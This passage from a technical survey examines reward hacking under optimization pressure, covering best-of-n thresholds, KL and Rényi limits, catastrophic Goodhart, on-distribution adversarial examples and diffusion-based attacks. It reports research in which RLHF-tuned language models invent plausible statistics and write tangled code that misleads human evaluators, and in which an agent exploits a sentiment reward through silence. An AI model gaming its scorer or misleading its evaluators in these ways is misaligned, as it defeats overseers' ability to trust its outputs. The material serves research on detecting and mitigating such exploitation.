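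The clearest evidence of exploitation is in the individual decisions. For 40 of the cases, Khattar and colleagues counted the times the robot chose an unsafe movement that the verifier had predicted to be safe. When positions were noisy and they picked the best candidate with no predicted violation, the count rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. It rose from 17 to 50 with an unresponsive simulated arm and from 16 to 42 with an overresponsive one. These counts are small, since 400 episodes can contain up to 16,000 decisions, but a safety filter that relies on the same verifier can't catch any of these unsafe choices.

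Violations still fell slightly overall because a larger n also gives the verifier more safe movements to choose from. As n grows, the verifier gets better at avoiding the violations it can predict, but those it can't predict become more common.

### When quality must start to fall

Khalaf and colleagues, who proposed Best-of-Poisson sampling, also worked out when a larger n starts to do harm. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs whose score beats a fraction u of the base policy's draws. Best-of-n weights each u by n·u^(n−1). Differentiating the weighted average with respect to n gives the rate at which true quality changes:

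∫ q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du

The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive when u is above e^(−1/n) and negative when u is below it, so raising n slightly moves probability from outputs below this point to outputs above it. The point is at about the 90th percentile of scores when n = 10 and the 99th when n = 100. Quality falls when the outputs that gain probability are worse, on a weighted average, than those that lose it. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the n at which the rate reaches zero and quality peaks.

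As n grows without limit, average quality approaches that of the very highest-scored outputs. If those outputs are worse than the average at some smaller n, quality must fall at some point as n increases. For example, suppose an output at score quantile u has quality q(u) = u − u²⁰, which stays close to u for most outputs, peaks near the 85th percentile and drops to zero at the top. Average quality is then 0.45 for a single draw, 0.63 at n = 5, 0.45 at n = 20 and 0.16 at n = 100.

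Khalaf and colleagues also state that average quality has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded measure of true quality. This holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises, as when a reward model is reliable up to some percentile and misleading above it, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose an output is good if its score beats between 50% and 80% of draws, or more than 99.9%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output 30% of the time at n = 1, 39% at n = 2, 3% at n = 20 and 63% at n = 1,000, which makes two turning points.

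HedgeTune, their method for avoiding the decline, finds the peak from a sample of outputs that have both reward-model scores and true ratings, which might come from a judge that is too slow or expensive to use on every request. It converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which the average true rating's rate of change is zero. It can also find the best mean for Best-of-Poisson or the best λ for soft best-of-n.

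In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. They then trained small reward models on labels from a stronger one, with 25% label noise in some runs. When exploitation appeared, tuning λ recovered the peak true quality. In cases where the reward model was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, which gives the base policy.

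HedgeTune can't improve the scorer or identify which high-rated output is the exploit, and it needs some true ratings first. Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection on their robots without this tuning, using four fixed strengths at n = 75. With an unresponsive simulated arm, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Gains were similar with an overresponsive arm, but with noisy positions the best setting added only 1.3 points of safe completion. No strength was best on both measures for every kind of error.

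Refitting the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results. For noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

### What the base policy ruled out

In these experiments, best-of-n selected only outputs that the base policy had produced, which makes some failures practically impossible. Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries came from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point, and best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to move that far. The laundry answer that fooled Yu and colleagues' reward model was wrong but a readable attempt at the problem.

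The base policy gave no such protection against mistakes it already made often. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% at the best n to 1.7% at n = 512, so wrong answers rose from 82.7% of the output to 98.3%, a factor of only 1.19, far below the cap of 512.

The cap also limits only increases in an output's probability, so best-of-n can still make good outputs much rarer. At n = 512, about 99.4% of selected answers come from the top 1% of ratings. If correct answers rarely reach the top 1%, they will rarely be selected, however common they are among the rest.

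## Does a small KL divergence guarantee good outputs?

Developers who tune a generator against a scorer usually limit its KL divergence from the original model, and best-of-n sampling also keeps this divergence small. But two policies with equal divergence can produce a particular exploit at very different rates.

### What a budget of 3 nats allows

Suppose the base policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and the scorer rates it above everything else. A tuned policy that produces it with probability a, and keeps all other outputs in their original proportions, has a divergence of

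KL = a·ln(a/10⁻⁶) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − 10⁻⁶))

At a = 0.26, the exploit contributes 0.26 × 12.47, or 3.24 nats, and the other outputs contribute 0.74 × ln 0.74, or −0.22. The KL divergence is 3.02 nats, so a policy with a budget of 3 nats can produce the exploit in about 26% of its outputs.

Best-of-n sampling reaches the same KL divergence at n = 54, because ln 54 − 53/54 ≈ 3.01. But it makes any output at most 54 times as likely, so it returns the exploit at most 0.0054% of the time. The tuned policy made the exploit 260,000 times as likely.

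The difference arises because KL divergence is an average. The exploit's log-ratio is 12.5, but its weight in the average is only 26%, and the other outputs lower the average slightly. Making the exploit rarer under the base policy doesn't help much, because an exploit that the base policy produces once in a trillion outputs could still make up 12% of the tuned policy's outputs within 3 nats.

Between the KL divergence and a density-ratio cap lies a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order α averages the density ratio raised to the power α − 1, takes the logarithm and divides by α − 1. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows without limit. A limit of 3 nats on each measure allows these maximum probabilities for the one-in-a-million exploit:

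| Measure limited to 3 nats | Highest probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 26% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.44% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 0.006% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.002% |

An optimizer won't necessarily use its KL budget this way. If ordinary scores are normally distributed, using 3 nats to favor ordinary high-scoring outputs raises the average score by 2.45 standard deviations. Using all 3 on the exploit raises it more only if the exploit scores more than about 9.5 standard deviations above average. So the danger depends on how extreme the scorer's errors can get.

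### When the scorer's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability P(x) of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx)·P(x) grows without limit for every positive s.

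If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. One such policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in the average. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so the average rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is about (c/t)·ln((c/t)/P(t)), where P(t) is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. With heavy tails, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

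Taking c = 10, this table compares a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, P(t) = e^(−t):

| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 15 points in every heavy-tailed case and 10 in every exponential one. If true quality is light-tailed, the change in average quality approaches zero as the divergence does. The whole gain in score then comes from error, and the policy is no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

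If the score has light tails, by contrast, a bounded divergence bounds the gain in score, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independence lets exp(λ·(quality + error)) split into exp(λ·quality) times exp(λ·error), so tilting raises quality as though the error weren't there, but part of the divergence goes into raising the error. When both follow the same bell curve, 3 nats raise average quality by 1.73 standard deviations, against 2.45 with an error-free scorer.

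The light-tail condition needs to be slightly stronger. Suppose quality exceeds v with probability e^(−2v) and error exceeds x with probability e^(−x). Average quality under the tilted distribution is then 1/(2 − λ), which rises only from 0.5 to 1 as λ goes from 0 to 1, where the average error becomes infinite. Tails thinner than exponential, such as those of a bell curve, avoid this.

Independence is a much stronger assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They describe a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre outputs. Nearly all outputs above a high enough score are mediocre ones that the scorer overrated by chance. They suggest that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

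That impression comes from tests on two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's ratings of random token strings closely followed a bell curve, as did Starling's ratings of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's ratings of random strings was ambiguous. Sampling rarely finds extreme ratings, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for strings that Starling rates highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using this string in 1% of responses would increase a policy's KL divergence from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise its average rating by about 0.02.

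The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out more damaging ones. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find a catastrophic policy, only that the KL divergence wouldn't reveal it. Developers can remove the risk by capping the score, but a cap distorts the goal when true quality is heavy-tailed, as a trader's profits are.

Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem when outputs are selected by score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, average quality returns to the base policy's level as the score threshold for accepting outputs rises. Best-of-n limits how quickly this happens. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for tails like exp(−t^θ), the score gained by best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln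 n)^(1/θ). A limit on the Rényi divergence gives a similar guarantee, but a KL limit doesn't when θ is below 1. Both results bound only the score, which can still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by tuning a small Qwen language model against a smaller reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold scorer. The smaller reward model was roughly light-tailed, so they made its tails heavy by raising each rating to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship between the smaller model's score and the gold score.

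This is a stress test, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models behave this way. They also held the penalty weight fixed. A Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so a higher-order penalty at the same weight is also stronger, which may explain some of the improvement. The transformation would not affect best-of-n, since raising ratings to a power doesn't change their ranking.

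### When the prior only imitates trusted people

A developer may want an agent to stay close to what trusted people would do, but can measure its distance only from a model of those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, because the model differs from the people, a KL limit can fail to keep the agent close to what they would do.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good outputs, partly because KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose the people a model imitates never take an action, and the model takes it once in 1,000 decisions but otherwise matches them. The divergence of the people from the model, which imitation training minimizes, is only about 0.001 nats. A tuned policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

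More training data might seem to solve this, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it hardly helps an idealized imitator. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
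2. Write a rival hypothesis that makes identical predictions until the event happens, then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward.
3. The demonstrations can't separate the two, so the rival loses weight only for its extra program length.
4. If the extra part takes Δ bits, the imitator must give reward-maximizing behaviour after the event a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ).
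5. An agent can wait for the event and then maximize reward, at a cost of at most about 0.69·Δ nats.

The extra part can be short even if the resulting behaviour is complicated, because "search for the plan with the highest expected reward" is a short program. An extra 100 bits would add at most 69 nats to the KL divergence, whether the agent then acts for a day or a century. With more demonstrations, some simple events will already have happened, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

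The proof assumes an agent clever enough to find such plans, and the agent causes harm only where near-maximal reward is harmful. Because no real network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, Cohen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary language model shows the same weakness.

They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive each student reply was. The agent also started as Mixtral, and the design of its network kept its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole 256-token conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

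The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent with 20 nats spent much of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, silence was cheap, because Mixtral tends to continue the pattern. The agent with 10 nats managed this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

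| Comparison | More optimized teacher judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent can always produce a kind of conversation that Mixtral produces only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student's remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one real conversation in 22,000. The agent had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it. A density-ratio cap would have the same weakness, because it limits how many times larger the agent's probabilities can be than Mixtral's, not how many times larger they can be than people's.

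The experiment tested only part of the theory, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons other than maximizing reward. The result does show that a seemingly tight budget of about 0.04 nats per token can change the character of a conversation. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

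Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the hypotheses that remain plausible after the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator assigns 0.5 and 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the plausible hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrators, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrators.

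The method needs someone to answer its requests for help. The sum over time of the cube of the ask-for-help probability is finite, so requests become rarer, but the probability could still be nearly 1% after a million decisions. The method is also impossible to compute exactly. Cohen and colleagues know of no language model trained this way, and they are reluctant to trust a collection of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

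### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues treat KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference and don't present the penalty as a safety limit. The base policy is the prior, and exp(λ·score) is the strength of the evidence that an output is good. The tilted distribution is the posterior, which training approximates. On this view, the penalty is part of the developer's question, which is what the base model would write if the text were good. This also explains why the answer is a varied distribution rather than a single best sentence.

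Under the Bayesian reading, the output is only as good as the evidence. If a reward model overrates an answer by 10 points, the update at λ = 1 treats the error as evidence of 22,000 to 1 in that answer's favour. Setting λ = 5 counts the same evidence five times. *GARDO* (2025), on tuning image generators, notes that when the prior makes two outputs equally likely, only the score distinguishes them. If the score then wrongly favours the worse output by 2 points, setting λ = 2 makes that output 55 times as likely as the better one.

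Other researchers reject the Bayesian account as a goal. They argue that developers normally want the best output, and that those who want variety should reward it directly, since closeness to web text is a poor substitute for quality or variety. They value the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and changing slowly enough for people to update the reward model. Defenders answer that feedback on hard questions may never be reliable, which would be a lasting reason to stay near existing data.

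*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that developers have generally dropped the KL penalty in recent training on problems with checkable answers, though some keep it for stability. Gao and colleagues had already found that the penalty did little more than early stopping.

Developers who treat ratings as evidence can also look for better evidence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers experts should label when they can label only a limited number. In its simplified model, the base policy almost always gives a good answer, and a large set of rare bad answers shares the remaining probability. The scorer overrates every bad answer but looks accurate on ordinary samples. Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers with a combined probability of 0.1%. By the paper's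 theorem, if an expert labels 1.8 million ordinary samples, there is a 95% probability that about a dozen or more bad answers will remain uncorrected, and these come to dominate the outputs as λ grows.

One proposal is to correct the flawed scorer with labeled samples from the policy that results from optimizing against it, giving extra weight to that policy's rarer outputs. About 20,000 labels are then enough to find every bad answer with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, this correction reduced reward hacking, while correcting the scorer on the base model's samples didn't. The method assumes that the scorer's errors are limited in size, which developers usually can't verify.

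### Limiting where an agent goes

An agent that acts many times can stay close to the base policy at each decision and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose score penalizes the cost of insulin. The controller gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. The average divergence per decision is small, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

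Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average density ratio under the new policy minus 1 and so penalizes large ratios heavily. At about 3 nats of KL, the χ² divergence is 26 for best-of-54 and about 67,000 for the policy that produces the one-in-a-million exploit 26% of the time.

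Their theorem gives a guarantee on true quality. Let r be the correlation between score and true reward over what the base policy does. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(score gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

With r = 0.9, a χ² divergence of 4 and a score gain of 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.70. If r is 0.5 instead, the lower bound drops to −0.46, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem needs no assumption about tails, because the χ² divergence already penalizes shifting probability toward rare outputs.

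They estimated the divergence with a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and tested it in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin control and a small tomato-watering game. They also tuned a language model, where one response is one decision and the two kinds of penalty coincide. The table shows median true reward, with higher values better. For the language model, a larger reward model stands in for true reward:

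| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Score, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

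The penalty on visited states helped most with insulin, where the action penalty gained nothing over the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, it prevented the collapse but captured only about a tenth of the available improvement. The table uses the best penalty weight for each method. A developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess that weight, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty worked over a wider range of weights.

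Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, point out that keeping an agent near a trusted policy often prevents some legitimate improvement. Sometimes no penalty weight makes the intended policy score highest. Suppose, as an invented example, that the intended policy gains 2 points at a divergence of 4, and the exploiting policy gains 10 points at a divergence of 5. After the penalty, the intended policy beats the trusted policy only if the weight is below 0.5, and beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 8.

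Opryshko and colleagues instead screen the agent's experiences. When a new experience looks surprising, the method forecasts how the agent would behave after training with it and without it. A reward model, initially trained on exploit-free data, rates both forecasts, and the agent discards the experience if learning from it would lower the rating. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the screened agent matched one trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the score.

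The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that rates the forecasts. If its estimates are always within ε of the truth, accepting an experience can leave the agent at most 2ε worse off than rejecting it. That limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could accumulate over a long run. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues also had to build a version of each task with the exploit removed, which requires knowing the exploit.

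## Can typical-looking outputs still fool a scorer?

A generative prior suppresses scorer errors that lie far from the data, like the static that CLIP rated above real photographs. It helps much less with errors on ordinary outputs. For instance, CLIP mistakes some real photographs of viaducts for steel arch bridges, and a penalty on unusual images wouldn't stop an optimizer from returning one of those photographs.

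### Errors on the data itself

A classifier can have adversarial examples that lie on the data distribution, although some researchers had suggested that they always lie slightly off it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task whose distribution they knew exactly. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, which kept them on the data distribution. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

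Every point on a sphere has the same density, so even a perfect prior would rate the errors as typical.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have such errors. It computes α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are learned weights, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. This is correct for every point only if every weight lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so its sum depends on the average weight, which was within the range. If the average is 0.8 and one weight is 1.2, a random inner point gives a sum of about 0.8, which is correct. But an inner point on that weight's axis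 gives 1.2, so the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate of such a network at less than one in a billion. Best-of-1,000 sampling from the true distribution would therefore return an error less than once in a million attempts, and a policy that produced only errors would be more than 20 nats from the prior. Limiting how far the policy's whole distribution can move from the prior therefore still works here. Checking whether each output looks typical does not, because the errors look typical too, and a gradient search finds them easily.

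They also proved that errors on this task must be close to most points unless they are extremely rare. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above any chosen equator has a standard deviation of only 0.045. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of about 0.10, so nearly every point is close to it. By their formula, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000 to double the average distance to an error.

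Real images are less uniform. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images and lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry would allow a digit classifier that is much harder to fool. *From Approximation to Emergence* also doubts that geometry alone explains adversarial examples in practice. Errors aren't inevitable on the spheres either. The simple network learned correct weights from 50 million training points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data.

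In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but that the network mislabels. The simple network trained on a million points fits his description, but the one trained on 50 million doesn't. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that with enough capacity and data, training on adversarial examples would probably remove them.

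### Realistic images that classifiers misread

Researchers test whether realistic images can fool a classifier by prompting a diffusion model for one class and using the classifier to steer it toward another. If the classifier predicts the second class but people still see the first, it has misclassified a realistic image.

In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) fooled ResNet-50 with 99.8% of the ImageNet images they generated this way. Image quality fell modestly, with FID rising from 12.3 to 16.2, although extremely strong steering gave unrealistic pictures. FID doesn't measure whether people would still name the intended class.

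Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, had 60 people label 200 small images and took the majority's answer for each:

| Images (50 of each) | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Real photographs, edited to fool the classifier | 2% | 94% |
| Generated images | 94% | 94% |
| Generated images, steered to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

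The classifier's accuracy is 0% because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only steered images that it got wrong. People still saw the intended class in 70% of these, so most were real classifier errors. In the rest, the steering had probably changed or spoiled the picture. The edits can be small but meaningful. Removing a little fish from one photograph made a classifier mistake a tiger shark for a hammerhead.

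Images steered against one classifier often fail to fool others. Only 20.5% of AdvDiff's images fooled a deeper version of ResNet, and 14.9% fooled Inception-v3. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, found that such steering barely changed how the images looked. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls samples toward realistic images while the classifier's gradient pulls them toward the nearest image the classifier gets wrong, which usually looks almost identical to a realistic one. A diffusion prior may therefore let pixel-level exploits through if they are small enough.

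Ordinary test errors tend to fool many classifiers at once. A classifier that associates sharks with the sea may misread a shark lying on sand, and other classifiers trained on similar photographs often learn the same shortcut. NatADiff imitates these errors by steering toward images that contain real elements of the wrong class. The table shows how often classifiers got the images wrong when the steering used ResNet-50:

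| Images | ResNet-50 | Average of eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Photographs with tiny pixel changes | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| AdvDiff's method | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 64.3% |

The other eight include two classifiers trained to resist attacks, which NatADiff fooled 65% and 67% of the time. Such training usually protects against small pixel changes, which NatADiff doesn't depend on. Combining several scorers would also help less against these images than against pixel-level exploits, because scorers that rely on the same cues make the same errors.

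The success rates probably overstate the classifiers' faults, because they include every image that a classifier assigned to another class, even if a person would have done the same. A burger with real features of a banana is more ambiguous than one with altered pixels. Collins and colleagues say that visible artifacts inflated the success rate when they steered images against the largest classifier toward randomly chosen classes.

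### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also defend a classifier. The defender adds noise to each image to mask small malicious changes, and the diffusion model removes the noise before the classifier processes the image. Kollovieh and colleagues reported that a variant of this defence kept accuracy on small images at 90% to 92% under attacks that did not account for the cleaning step.

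*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) disputes the assumption that cleaning returns an image to the natural distribution. The diffusion model is itself a neural network with errors, and the paper argues that an attacker who takes gradients through it can make it produce images that the classifier misreads. It attributes earlier, more favourable results to faulty gradient calculations and to testing only one random cleaning per image. When a single failure among several cleanings counted as a successful attack, accuracy fell below 17.19%. A majority vote over many cleaned copies restored some protection, but a modified attack defeated that too. The same weakness should affect optimizers such as DOODL that follow a scorer's gradient through a whole generator, since they can exploit the generator's errors as well as the scorer's.

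Cleaning is also less effective against images that already look natural. Dai and colleagues tested DiffPure, an established cleaning method, on attacks against ResNet-50. Afterwards, 22.2% of pixel-level attacks still worked, compared with 41.6% of AdvDiff's images and 75.2% of images from a version of AdvDiff that accepts any wrong label.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Reward models learn from people's judgements, so an answer that fools people may fool the reward model too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both approval and correctness on tasks with known answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes tuning against a reward model.)

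In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. It had first learned to imitate human-written answers and arguments. Wen and colleagues then tuned it in two separate runs, one against a reward model trained on ratings of such arguments and the other against one trained on general comparisons between chatbots. In the second task, a coding model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated how participants in a pilot study checked programs, which was mostly with a few simple tests of their own.

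Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run:

| Task and training scorer | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

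Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. When Wen and colleagues tuned the models on true correctness instead, correctness rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading outputs came from the flawed scorers rather than from tuning in general. Participants spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being careless.

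Before tuning, the question-answering model already made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After tuning, it made up plausible statistics and kept its arguments consistent. The tuned coding model wrote more tangled programs, which were harder to check by reading. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the participants wrote, although training had never included those tests. In one case, the tuned model's program satisfied the participants despite passing only 26.8% of the full tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test they tried.

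These were small models, and the evaluators had little time. More time or expertise might have reduced the effect, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. Still, the result makes human ratings a weaker check on exploitation, because hurried evaluators can approve more outputs as the score rises even when no more of them are correct. A detector that uses a model's internal signals did little better than chance at spotting the incorrect programs, although the same kind of detector works almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code.

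### Why a language prior contains convincing errors

People write many things that are fluent, confident and wrong. A language model's training text includes mistaken explanations, advertising and one-sided arguments, and the model learns to produce them about as often as they occur there. Truth affects a sentence's probability only through what people write and what the model has learned. If the model doesn't know a figure, a sentence with an invented figure can be as probable as the same sentence with the right one.

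The prior also gives high probability to some of the qualities that mislead people. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long, and all three qualities are common in human writing. Staying close to the prior removes garbled text that is easy to notice, such as the "pls halp" summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized policy, but a developer who spot-checks a few answers may still miss the convincing errors that remain.

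An invented example shows how little a policy has to change to become more misleading:

| Answer | Before tuning | After tuning | Chance that people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong and convincing | 10% | 40% | 80% |

Approval rises from 60% to 75% but accuracy stays at 50%, and people approve 70% of the wrong answers, up from 40%. The KL divergence is only 0.42 nats, and no answer becomes more than four times as likely. Limits on these two measures that are loose enough to allow best-of-4 sampling would also allow this change.

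## Does a more robust scorer need less of a prior?

A generative prior limits which outputs an optimizer is likely to reach, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors. Developers can also reduce those errors directly. The optimizer could then put more weight on the score before quality fell, and might need only a weak prior or none.

### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower its average loss on labelled images. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out as a min-max problem, lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

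min over θ of Σ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label, L is the loss, and Δ is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make, such as all changes no larger than ε. Training alternates between the two halves:

1. With the weights fixed, the computer takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss. After each step it pulls the image back into the allowed set if it has left.
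2. With the altered image fixed and its original label kept, the computer adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

For small ε, the worst change follows the gradient and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length. Adversarial training therefore penalizes steepness that doesn't help separate the classes.

An invented example shows why adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. Suppose a beak identifies birds correctly 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint, independent pixel patterns, each averaging +0.03 for birds and −0.03 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely mostly on the patterns. An attacker who shifts each pattern by 0.06 toward the wrong class makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time without visibly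 changing the beak. Adversarial training against this attack makes the classifier rely on the beak instead, and its accuracy on unaltered images drops to 95%.

Real photographs seem to contain such patterns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a classifier only on adversarial examples. For instance, a picture of a bird would be altered so that another network classified it as a bicycle, then labelled "bicycle". The classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

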